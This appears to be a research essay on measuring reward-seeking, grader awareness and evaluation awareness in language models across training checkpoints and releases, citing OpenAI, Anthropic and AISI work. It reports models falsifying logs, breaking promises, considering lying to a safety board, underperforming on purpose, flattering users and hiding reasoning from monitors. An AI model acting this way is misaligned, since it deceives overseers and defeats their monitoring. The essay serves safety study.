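The method reveals little about why a model wants to please its grader. The model might value a high score for its own sake, or it might use the score to get something else, such as avoiding further training that would change its goals. Both kinds of model would follow the grader and show a large gap, but they could behave very differently once the grader had no power over them, because a model that used approval as a means would have no reason to keep seeking it. Reviewers could try to separate them by adding documents that say the scores are thrown away and never affect training. If the gap disappeared, approval was probably a means. If it remained, the model might value approval for its own sake, or it might not have believed the documents.

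The evidence also comes mostly from short, simple programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since a model might think about graders when programming but not in conversation. Someone would have to repeat the work on long research projects, where the risks may be greater.

A small gap may just mean that the training failed to change the model's beliefs. Models sometimes recalled the documents when asked directly but not while working, and the researchers had to adjust the training repeatedly to get reliable results. A more capable model might also notice that someone had altered its beliefs.

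The extra training can weaken the motive that the test is meant to measure. Before that training, the three authority-pleasing models chose their trained authority's option in 67% to 72% of a separate set of tasks. Afterwards, they chose it in 37% to 46%, still about three times as often as either alternative.

Random variation limits how small a change the method can detect. The researchers repeated one fine-tuning run five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, and the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. That suggests a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for one rate. A gap combines two rates, and a change between versions combines two gaps, so the standard deviation of a change would be about 3.4 points. A rise would have to exceed roughly 10 points to be more than three standard deviations. The true threshold is probably higher, because the five runs shared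 more than 80% of their documents.

If the documents make the grader sound more convincing than users, the bias should largely cancel out when reviewers compare versions, unless newer versions absorb or recall the documents better. In checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, the gap measured with this method tended to grow during training.

### The sceptical reply

Some critics think such evidence doesn't show that models have "grader" motives. Much of what annoys people about AI models looks more like habit than the pursuit of a goal. If a user tells a model that a flattering phrase is irritating, and the model agrees but keeps using it, the model can hardly be trying to please that user. It may have learned the phrase because a grader once rewarded it, but that doesn't mean it is thinking about a grader now.

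The contrastive method addresses part of this objection, because a fixed habit doesn't add to the gap. A model with a large gap is adapting to what it has learned about the grader. But the method doesn't show that every bad result of training on scores has the same cause. A model could have a large grader gap in programming and still flatter people purely out of habit.

Critics also point out that the same models usually do ordinary work without trying to maximise a score. They argue that the models have learned to chase scores in tasks that look like tests and to behave sensibly elsewhere. If so, reviewers can't assume that a rising gap on short programming exercises predicts worse behaviour in everyday use.

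Another objection is that understanding a task often includes working out how someone will judge the work. OpenAI's researchers count reasoning about grading and oversight that the task doesn't mention, and they found that such reasoning increased during some of OpenAI's training. But a prompt rarely states everything its writer considers part of the task. This objection applies less to the contrastive method, because its documents state that users want the opposite of what the grader wants.

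Even so, a model could follow the grader for an innocent reason. According to one of the invented documents, graders treat comprehensions as a strong sign of expertise in Python. A model might use them because it defers to experts, even if most users prefer loops. Deference to experts could explain part of the gap in an ordinary model, but it is a less natural explanation for the rise from 33 to 86 points, since both versions were given the same documents and differed mainly in that one had learned to cheat on tests.

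### Testing a flagged latent

The contrastive method tests a whole model, so a large gap does not show which latents are responsible. Reviewers could combine it with steering to investigate a latent that model diffing had flagged. They would make the two copies with opposite beliefs, measure the gap, and measure it again while suppressing the hidden-test latent in both. They would also measure how often the code worked on ordinary tasks where the grader rewarded what the user wanted.

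| Effect of suppressing the latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Code works less often, gap stays the same | The model uses the latent mainly as an engineer would |
| Gap shrinks, code works as well as before | The latent helps the model follow the grader against the user |
| Code works less often and gap shrinks | The latent serves both purposes, or steering has done general damage |
| Neither changes | The latent has little effect, or other latents can replace it |

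The reviewers should suppress random latents by the same amount to see how far the gap moves by chance. They should also ask the copies what the grader and users prefer, because the gap would also shrink if suppression had only made the model forget the documents. And they should measure a gap between two authorities that don't include the grader, such as users and the company's leadership. If that gap shrank just as much, the latent would probably concern authorities in general.

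To look for drift, they could repeat the test on an old version and a new one. Let Δ(t) be the grader gap in version t and Δ₀(t) the gap with the latent suppressed. The latent's contribution is then

C(t) = Δ(t) − Δ₀(t)

Suppose suppressing the latent lowers the gap from 20 to 18 points in the old version and from 35 to 15 in the new one. The latent's contribution to the gap has risen from 2 points to 20, which would be evidence that the new version relies on it more to follow the grader. If the latent had grown stronger only because the model had become a better engineer, its contribution should have stayed about the same.

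The test would be too expensive to run on thousands of latents. For one coding feature and one rival authority, reviewers need two fine-tuned copies of each version. Covering all three features and six pairs of authorities takes 36 copies per version. Reviewers could reuse the copies for different latents, but they would have to confirm that fine-tuning had not changed what each latent represents. The test is therefore better suited to a few latents that have already shown a long-term trend.

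### A comparable test for influence-seeking

Kaplan's questions about offers of extra access measure something close to influence-seeking, but the answers don't reveal why a model accepts. A model might accept administrator rights because the task needs them, as an engineer would, or because it seeks influence and wants to keep them afterwards. A large grader gap would not reveal the motive either, since a model might please its grader to gain influence later or because it values high scores for their own sake.

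Højmark and colleagues suggest that contrastive beliefs could measure other dispositions. In some of their programming tasks, a model can disable a monitor or interfere with its successor's training, but they used these tasks only to measure coding style.

A test for influence-seeking could use two equally effective software tools, A and B. One copy of the model would learn that using A gives an AI permanent access to a company's systems, and that users prefer B. The other copy would learn the reverse. The influence gap would be

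R(A gives lasting access, users prefer B) − R(B gives lasting access, users prefer A)

where R is the share of tasks in which the model chooses A. A model that served users would have a negative gap, while one that sought lasting access would have a positive gap. The documents would have to make clear that the extra access did not help with the current task, since otherwise a careful engineer might choose it too. Researchers would also need to try the test on models trained to seek influence and on models trained only to please a grader, to check that the gap was large for the first group and not for the second.

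## What tracking reward-seeking through training has shown

A training run produces many checkpoints, usually much closer together than public releases, so it is a good place to look for slow drift. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tracked reward-seeking, or reasoning closely related to it, through training runs, and both found a clear increase between early and late checkpoints. But the increase was often so gradual or uneven that comparing neighbouring checkpoints could have missed it, and some behavioural tests showed no overall change.

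### What o3 wrote about its graders

The most detailed measurements come from o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of checkpoints from a part of this run that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve capabilities.

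The researchers counted how often the model's reasoning showed *metagaming*, their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario. In tabletop games, players metagame when they use knowledge their characters don't have, such as avoiding a door because the rule book says it is trapped. A model's reasoning can count as metagaming even if the model is wrong about how the scoring works or can't tell whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use.

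In one test, the model filled in a private survey that would determine what powers it received in a later deployment. It then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would deny the powers if the answers looked too power-seeking. A late checkpoint considered lying to the board, but noted the risk that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two copies.

In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run, although training included no such tests. On difficult engineering tasks, this share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task. Reviewers who looked only for remarks about alignment tests would therefore have missed the change on engineering tasks.

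In a test where the model could falsify logs to avoid penalties, metagaming rose steadily from 2% to 20.6%. A steady rise is the hardest pattern to catch by comparing each checkpoint with the last. If this rise had been spread evenly over 20 checkpoints, each would have added about one percentage point. With 1,000 answers per checkpoint, the first step would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, while the rise over the whole run would be nearly 14 times its standard error.

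The model's actions changed much less than its reasoning. In the survey test, the model considered more and more ways someone might check or reward its answers, but its rate of misaligned actions rose and fell with no significant net change. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints might have flagged some of these movements, even though they cancelled out. Successful reward hacking during training also stayed very rare. But the model increasingly searched the computer environment for a grader it assumed was there.

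OpenAI checked whether the model mentioned graders more often simply because it was writing more. In the log test, its reasoning stayed about the same length while metagaming increased.

Another experiment tested whether the model's incentives mattered. In one version, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In the other, scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version. If the increase had come from a general habit of talking about tests, it should have appeared in both.

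OpenAI says that metagaming also increased during more recent training runs. However, the detailed figures are for o3 and come mostly from what the model wrote, which doesn't establish how much its beliefs about graders influenced what it did.

### Four checkpoints with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues tested the effect of those beliefs with the contrastive method, which gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader and a rival authority want. They applied it to four checkpoints from early to late in the same o3 run, using 14 sets of programming tasks. They collected about 25,000 answers for each checkpoint and pair of authorities.

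As training went on, the model on average sided more with the grader against each of its rivals: users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed flat or changed much less. If later checkpoints had just learned the documents better, those gaps should also have grown wherever the model already favoured one side. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether longer reasoning had helped later checkpoints recall the documents, and concluded that none of the alternatives they examined could adequately explain the shift toward the grader.

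For each of the three rivals, they calculated a probability of 1.000, to three decimal places, that the average grader gap had grown between the early and late checkpoints. This calculation accounts for the limited number of answers but not for chance differences between fine-tuning runs, and it compares only the two ends of the run.

The gap grew less regularly from one checkpoint to the next. On short Python tasks and a task that involved a promise, the rise was pronounced and "nearly monotonic", meaning that the gap grew at almost every step. Comparing two neighbouring checkpoints could therefore have shown no rise, or even a slight fall. On programming tasks with ethical dilemmas and on multi-step programming exercises, even the comparison of early with late checkpoints showed clear growth only against some rivals. The change against others was uncertain or slightly negative.

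A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. In the promise task, the model must assure a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, and it then has to break its word to complete the work. Højmark and colleagues taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. They then measured how often each copy broke its promise:

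| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also widened greatly in a test of whether the model would falsify reports to a regulator.

These results show how an ordinary comparison could mislead reviewers. If they had tested only the copies that believed the grader rewards honesty, they would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training had made the model more honest. The model had actually become more responsive to its grader in both directions, only one of which looks like misbehaviour. Many alignment tests may resemble the honesty condition, because a model that recognises such a test will probably expect its graders to reward honesty.

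The honesty experiment used only the early and late checkpoints, so it doesn't show how the change was spread between them. Each rate came from about 300 answers, so the gap would have to change by roughly 15 points to exceed three standard errors. Three equal steps of about 21 points would each have been detectable, but if the total rise of 62 points had happened in ten equal steps of about 6 points, no single comparison of neighbouring checkpoints would have been likely to detect it.

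Even distant checkpoints can score similarly on a different measure. Højmark and colleagues also ran tests designed to provoke reward-seeking directly, without changing the model's beliefs first. The two checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of the transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The results may be similar because the model recognised some of these tests.

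The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training still comes from one run of one model family, and Højmark and colleagues caution that other training set-ups could give different results.

### Unspoken awareness in Claude's training

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders that a model doesn't write down. It covered this in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview and in the cards for two later models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

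The main tool is a natural language autoencoder, a network that translates a model's activations into short, plain-language descriptions. It generates a new description for each set of activations, whereas a latent has one label for all the texts that activate it. The descriptions are sometimes wrong, and Anthropic does not treat them as a reliable record of the model's internal reasoning.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes, each a single attempt at a task, from across the model's reinforcement learning. It chose 50 tokens at random from the model's side of each episode, translated the activations at those tokens into text descriptions, and had Claude judge whether the descriptions concerned a grader. About 5% of episodes showed signs of grader awareness even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Some of these signs appeared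 while the model was writing ordinary code or text for a user.

The researchers also looked for *exploitative* awareness, in which the model seems to adapt its behaviour to game the grader. This occurred in 0.5% of episodes, including some whose prompts mentioned grading. Anthropic calls the method preliminary. It suspects that the 5% figure may be too low, because the researchers examined only a small fraction of each episode.

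A reward-seeking rate averaged over all of training can't reveal drift. An average of 5% could come from a constant rate of 5% or from a steady rise from zero to 10%.

Anthropic did see a change in what Opus 4.8 wrote. An early snapshot, asked to schedule a social media post, listed what "the grader probably checks", although nobody had mentioned a grader. In another case, the user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and didn't ask the user about it. Anthropic found these cases concerning because they suggested that the model prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. Anthropic saw no clear instances in the final model, which also behaved better overall than its predecessors. But the average of 5% doesn't show whether unspoken awareness had declined as well.

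The June system card for Fable 5 does report a trend. Anthropic measured grader awareness in several snapshots of another version of the model, which differed from the released one in important ways. It divided the coding environments used in training into those with a high risk that the model would exploit an AI grader and those with a low risk. Three measures increased over training in the high-risk group:

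- passive awareness, in which the activations indicated only that a grader existed
- exploitative awareness
- written references to guidelines or instructions that were not in the task.

Passive awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. Written references were much rarer than signs in the activations, so a reviewer who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most episodes.

Anthropic checked the translations with probes. It made the probes by comparing the model's activations on a plain sentence about the assistant writing code with its activations on versions that mentioned training or grading. Probe scores were higher in the high-risk environments and, within them, higher in the episodes that the first method had flagged.

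The growth was concentrated in one group of environments, so an average over all of training would have made it look smaller. If a tenth of the episodes came from high-risk environments and awareness there rose by 10 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by only one point. Reviewers need to analyse different kinds of task separately to detect a change like this.

Anthropic also tried and failed to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic suggests that its dictionaries may have lacked the necessary latents, or that its procedure for interpreting them was inadequate, because grader awareness is a complex idea built from several simpler ones. A search of a crosscoder's dictionary could fail for the same reasons, even if awareness were increasing during training.

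Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's grader awareness in a sample of the high-risk environments. When writing to users, the model then became less likely to describe minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. It also earned lower scores from the graders of its behaviour, which suggests that those graders had been rewarding these habits. Its solutions to the programming problems stayed largely the same, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. Grader awareness in this experiment therefore mainly affected the model's presentation, whereas o3's beliefs about the grader had a large effect on its honesty.

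The experiment did not test whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit its tasks. Anthropic notes that testing this directly would mean strengthening the awareness instead of suppressing it, then checking whether exploitation increases.

Grader awareness was low in transcripts of the model's real use inside Anthropic, so comparing two versions on such transcripts could miss a change that was obvious in certain training environments. When Anthropic edited some training prompts to resemble real use, the three habits became less common and the scores fell, but grader awareness declined only modestly. Something else in the training prompts must also have encouraged the habits.

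OpenAI also found little metagaming in real use. People confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, reviewers would need about 78,000 replies per version to detect even a doubling from 0.03% to 0.06%. Training environments and targeted tests are much more practical for following a trend, though the model may behave differently elsewhere.

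Anthropic has continued to study the subject in later models, but its measures don't continue the same series. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share their weights, covers spoken grader awareness in a review of training data. For Mythos 5.2, one published measure is the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. That measure compares finished models and concerns tests in general, so it can't show how grader awareness changed during either model's training.

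### Words that changed their meaning

Reviewers who follow a model's written reasoning through a training run have to track changes in its vocabulary. Early in the o3 run, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean overseers or scoring systems outside the scenario. OpenAI's researchers identified these terms only after extensive manual reading.

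Counting words can badly misstate such a change. Suppose "scoreboard" appears in 1% of early answers and refers to an outside grader in a tenth of those. Later it appears in 5% of answers and refers to an outside grader in four-fifths of those. The word has become five times as common, but its use for an outside grader has become forty times as common, rising from 0.1% to 4% of answers. Reviewers who drew their word list from the first checkpoint might have left out "scoreboard" entirely.

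The model also seemed to use "Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything connected with safety or evaluation. In the five tests that OpenAI studied most closely, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI". A monitor that took the word literally would have concluded that the model was mistaken about who was testing it, but the model may have been using "Redwood" as a general term for such tests.

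Late in training, even familiar words became ambiguous. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and sometimes referred to "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same line of reasoning. This made it hard for the researchers to answer apparently simple questions, such as whether the model believed it was in an alignment test. One advantage of counting metagaming as a whole is that it doesn't require knowing which kind of outside scoring the model has in mind.

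If reviewers update their list of words at every checkpoint, some of the measured increase will come from the longer list. They can avoid this by rescoring the stored transcripts from every checkpoint with the new list, as they would after changing judges. People should also read a sample from each checkpoint, because an AI judge may misread words that have taken on new meanings. Reviewers may need to take similar care with Claude, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and fuller of jargon than earlier models'.

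### Reasoning that stops or goes unspoken

After the capabilities run, OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. Metagaming then changed very differently from one test to another:

| Test | Late capabilities checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| An impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid a bad outcome | 23.5% | 54.5% |

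The average metagaming rate across the three tests fell from 46.8% to 38.5%, so tracking only the average would miss that the rate more than doubled in one test. Misaligned actions in that test also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

The log test is harder to interpret. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% along with the metagaming, which looks like a great success. The model may have stopped thinking about graders and learned to be honest for better reasons. But it may also have gone on thinking about graders without writing it down. The spoken rate depends on both:

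spoken rate = rate of grader reasoning × share that the model writes down

If the model still reasoned about graders in 54.9% of its answers but wrote this down only one time in twenty, the measured rate would be 2.7%, the rate OpenAI observed. The written reasoning alone therefore cannot show whether the model reasoned about graders less often or only mentioned them less often.

The fall in misaligned actions doesn't show whether reward-seeking fell either. OpenAI points out that a model could get through safety training by slightly changing its estimate of what graders reward. It would then falsify fewer logs because it had learned that graders punish this, and it might not behave as well when it predicted that nobody was checking. OpenAI said it was working on ways to distinguish this from a real drop in reward-seeking.

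The contrastive method could help test whether the released model's honesty still depends on its grader, which would be the case if a copy of the model began falsifying logs again after learning that graders reward doing so. Højmark and colleagues tested o3 checkpoints from before safety training, so their results can't show whether this is true of the released model.

A model could realistically be aware of a grader without mentioning it, since the Claude results include signs of grader awareness in episodes where the model never mentioned one. Models may also be getting better at controlling what they write. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

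Reward-seeking could also appear to rise because a model writes down more of its thoughts. This may have contributed to the increase in o3's remarks about tests from 2% to 20.6%, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model also searched for graders more often, and its choices depended more on what it believed graders wanted. Neither measure relies on the model writing down its motives.

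Developers can make these measurements unreliable by training against them. OpenAI warns that if training penalises suspicious reasoning, or activations that a probe flags, the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing to reason in the same way. A falling score would then not be evidence of improvement. Anthropic never used its probe scores directly as a training signal for Mythos 5. But it sometimes fixed training problems that the probes had revealed, so the probes may still have indirectly influenced which tendencies survived.

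## Drift that built up across public releases

Developers rarely explain in public how an unwanted habit grew from one release to the next. In April 2026, OpenAI explained one that was mostly harmless. Its models had mentioned goblins more and more often across several releases over about half a year.

### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

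In March 2026, users and staff noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found the first clue to the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of them, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so they averaged about 78 times as many per answer as other responses.

The investigators then compared answers from the model's reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, one reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned these creatures.

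Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general style. Reusing the model's own answers as training data could then reinforce it. Investigators searched the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

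OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress the mentions. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

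### A change that OpenAI measured and set aside

Comparing successive versions detected the first step of the drift. OpenAI compared use of the word "goblin" before and after GPT-5.1 and found a large relative increase, but underestimated how much it mattered. Its judgement was reasonable if the only question was whether a few extra mentions would hurt anyone, but the increase was also a sign that something in training was rewarding a habit nobody had asked for. Breaking the figures down by personality in November might have exposed the cause four months earlier, although OpenAI doesn't report whether the mentions were already concentrated in answers from the Nerdy personality.

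Such a rise can look large or small depending on how reviewers express it. OpenAI gives no starting rate, but suppose "goblin" appeared in 1 of every 10,000 answers before GPT-5.1 and in 2.75 of every 10,000 afterward. The rise is 175% in relative terms but less than 0.02 percentage points in absolute terms. A rule that flags only changes of a percentage point or more would miss it. With separate samples and the usual error rates, reviewers would need about 96,000 answers per version to detect it. Checking that many is easy with ChatGPT's traffic and a word count, but much harder if a person or a judge model has to assess every answer.

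A feedback loop makes a small starting rate less reassuring, because each release can multiply the habit instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If the rate in this example grew by a factor of 2.75 at each of five releases, it would rise from 0.01% to about 1.6%, with nearly two-thirds of that growth in the last release. OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures for the later models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the goblin habit grew this way.

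A quirk can also pass from one release to the next through earlier models' answers reused as training data, even if the developer trains each release from scratch. It is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused answers, because OpenAI found the faulty reward only after it had started training that model.

Retiring the personality could also have hidden the trend from anyone who looked only at total goblin mentions. If Nerdy users had switched to ordinary answers and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen by about two-thirds. Suppose the rate in ordinary answers, which were the ones most people saw, then doubled with the next model. The total would still be almost a third lower than before the retirement. To notice the increase, reviewers would have to compare the two models on ordinary answers alone.

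The goblin references arose in a way that resembles proxy-seeking. OpenAI wanted a playful, nerdy style, its reward favoured a crude stand-in for that style, and the models learned the stand-in. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the models thought about the reward or mentioned goblins to earn it, and a learned habit explains the evidence well enough. The references were also unusually easy to track because investigators could search old and new answers for the word "goblin", whereas proxy-seeking has no single word to search for.

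### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The flattery in GPT-4o in April 2025 came in a single release. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as praising people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, so the reviewers knew it was possible.

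OpenAI normally tests small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company has not published an experiment that separates the effects of each change.

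For example, suppose the main signal makes up 80% of the total reward, and each of three new signals takes ten percentage points from it. Testing any one addition alone would involve a model trained with the main signal at 70%, but the model with all three would be trained with it at 50%, which might be too little to restrain flattery. Small changes can add up within one release as well as across many, and testing them separately won't show their combined effect.

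OpenAI did test the combined model, and most of the results were good:

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about tone and style |
| Dedicated test of sycophancy | None in the launch process |

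The experts had not specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, mainly because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

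The user trial was a poor check for this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the update had started to reward. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of honesty would do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be a better measure, but a model that flatters users could also keep them satisfied for a long time.

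This makes the GPT-4o update the closest of these public cases to proxy-seeking. Approval was a proxy for helpfulness, and the model pursued it at least in the sense that its answers won approval without being good for the user. The case doesn't establish reward-seeking, because a habit of flattery reinforced by clicks would look the same, and nobody has published a test that would distinguish the two.

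### Would a diff have caught it?

Anthropic has suggested that a diff might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but nobody has reported trying one. Outside researchers can't run one because OpenAI has not released the model's weights.

Some kind of comparison would probably have helped. Users noticed the change within days, so it should have stood out from noise far better than a small step in a slow drift. The expert testers had also sensed a problem without identifying it. Seeing a latent for flattery near the top of a list of differences could have helped them identify the problem and decide what to test next.

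However, the tool Anthropic had in mind, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, may not have been the best one. The earlier GPT-4o could surely represent flattery too, so the relevant latent would probably have been in the shared section of the dictionary. This crosscoder has also had trouble with closely related models, and two consecutive updates of GPT-4o would be about as closely related as any.

A simpler method would have been to give both versions the same questions from people with bad plans and count how often each version approved of the plans. After the rollback, OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. Those tests will help only with sycophancy, but a general comparison of versions might also find problems that nobody has thought of yet.

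OpenAI could settle the question by running several kinds of diff on the withdrawn update and the version before it, if it still has both. The reviewers should not know what they are looking for, and should also see pairs of updates that caused no trouble. Otherwise, a latent for flattery might seem like an obvious warning only because everyone already knows what happened.

Even a clear warning might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI overruled its testers because the numbers looked good, and a list of suspicious latents would have been more uncertain evidence against those numbers. The company has since promised to consider blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour, even when it can't measure them perfectly.

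### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Anthropic has worked hard to make its tests realistic, but its newer models still distinguish many of them from real work.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed Claude models real records of AI use and artificial reproductions of the same tasks, and asked which were which. Opus 4.7 was right 68% of the time and an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time, according to results that Anthropic published with Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Guessing would score 50% if half the records were real.

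These two figures measure the same thing, but they are weak evidence of a steady trend. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic announced shortly before Opus 4.7, also scored 79%, so the scores in order of announcement are 79%, 68% and 79%. This pattern is more consistent with an ability that improves with general capability than with one that grows with every release. The published results also omit the number of records. An 11-point difference would be less than two standard errors with 100 records per model, and about four with 500.

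Other measurements of evaluation awareness are harder to compare:

| What the test measures | Result |
|---|---|
| AISI: telling real records from reproductions when asked | Opus 4.7: 68%; Mythos Preview: 79%; Opus 4.8: 79% |
| AISI: unprompted remarks about being tested, when given a chance to sabotage research | Opus 4.7: 21.7%; Opus 4.8: 26.3% |
| AISI: the same remarks, when continuing sabotage already under way | Opus 4.7: 3.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.2% |
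| Anthropic: remarks about being tested in its automated audit | Sonnet 5: about 6% of transcripts |
| AISI: considering whether it was being evaluated, in one test before release | Mythos 5.2: 96% |

Only figures in the same row can show a change. The 79% for Opus 4.8 is accuracy on a sorting task, while the 96% for Mythos 5.2 is how often the model asked in its reasoning whether it was in a test, so the two figures don't show a continuing rise. A model could ask that question every time and still be unable to tell.

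The rows also differ in direction. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, spoken awareness rose in one of AISI's tests and fell in the other. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi points out a similar conflict in Anthropic's evidence. The company's own audit showed more spoken awareness in Opus 4.8 than in other recent models, while Petri, an openly available audit tool with fewer scenarios, showed the opposite.

Over a longer period, Anthropic's audit doesn't show a steady climb either. Spoken evaluation awareness was higher in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 than in the models that followed, and had risen only part of the way back by Opus 4.8. A reviewer would have seen a fall when comparing Opus 4.8 with Sonnet 4.5, but a rise when comparing it with Opus 4.7. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a substantial increase with Sonnet 5, mostly in the most extreme scenarios, and called evaluation awareness a trend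 that deserved close observation.

The series of outside tests also has gaps. AISI tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 alongside the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which is the right way to keep results comparable when the tests have improved. But in September, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

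In December, AISI warned more broadly in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from this work. So does the finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both results also appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, counts of written remarks may increasingly understate awareness.

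### What test recognition does to a trend line

Growing awareness can distort the measurement of every other disposition. Let a be the share of test situations that a model recognises as tests, r its rate of bad behaviour in those, and u its rate in the rest. The measured rate is then

x = a · r + (1 − a) · u

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it recognises as tests and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of the tests, reviewers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8.4%. If its successor recognises 60% of the tests, still misbehaves in 2% of those, and misbehaves in 14% of the rest, they will measure 6.8%. The new model would appear to have improved, although it had become worse in situations it didn't recognise as tests. Rerunning the same tests on an old anchor model would not correct this, because the two models would respond to the tests differently.

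Anthropic tried to estimate the effect of evaluation awareness on Opus 4.8 by suppressing directions for it inside the model. Misaligned behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, rose moderately. But suppressing unrelated directions also raised it, though by less, and the intervention made the model's output worse in general. Anthropic tentatively concluded that evaluation awareness might make the model slightly more honest and thorough.

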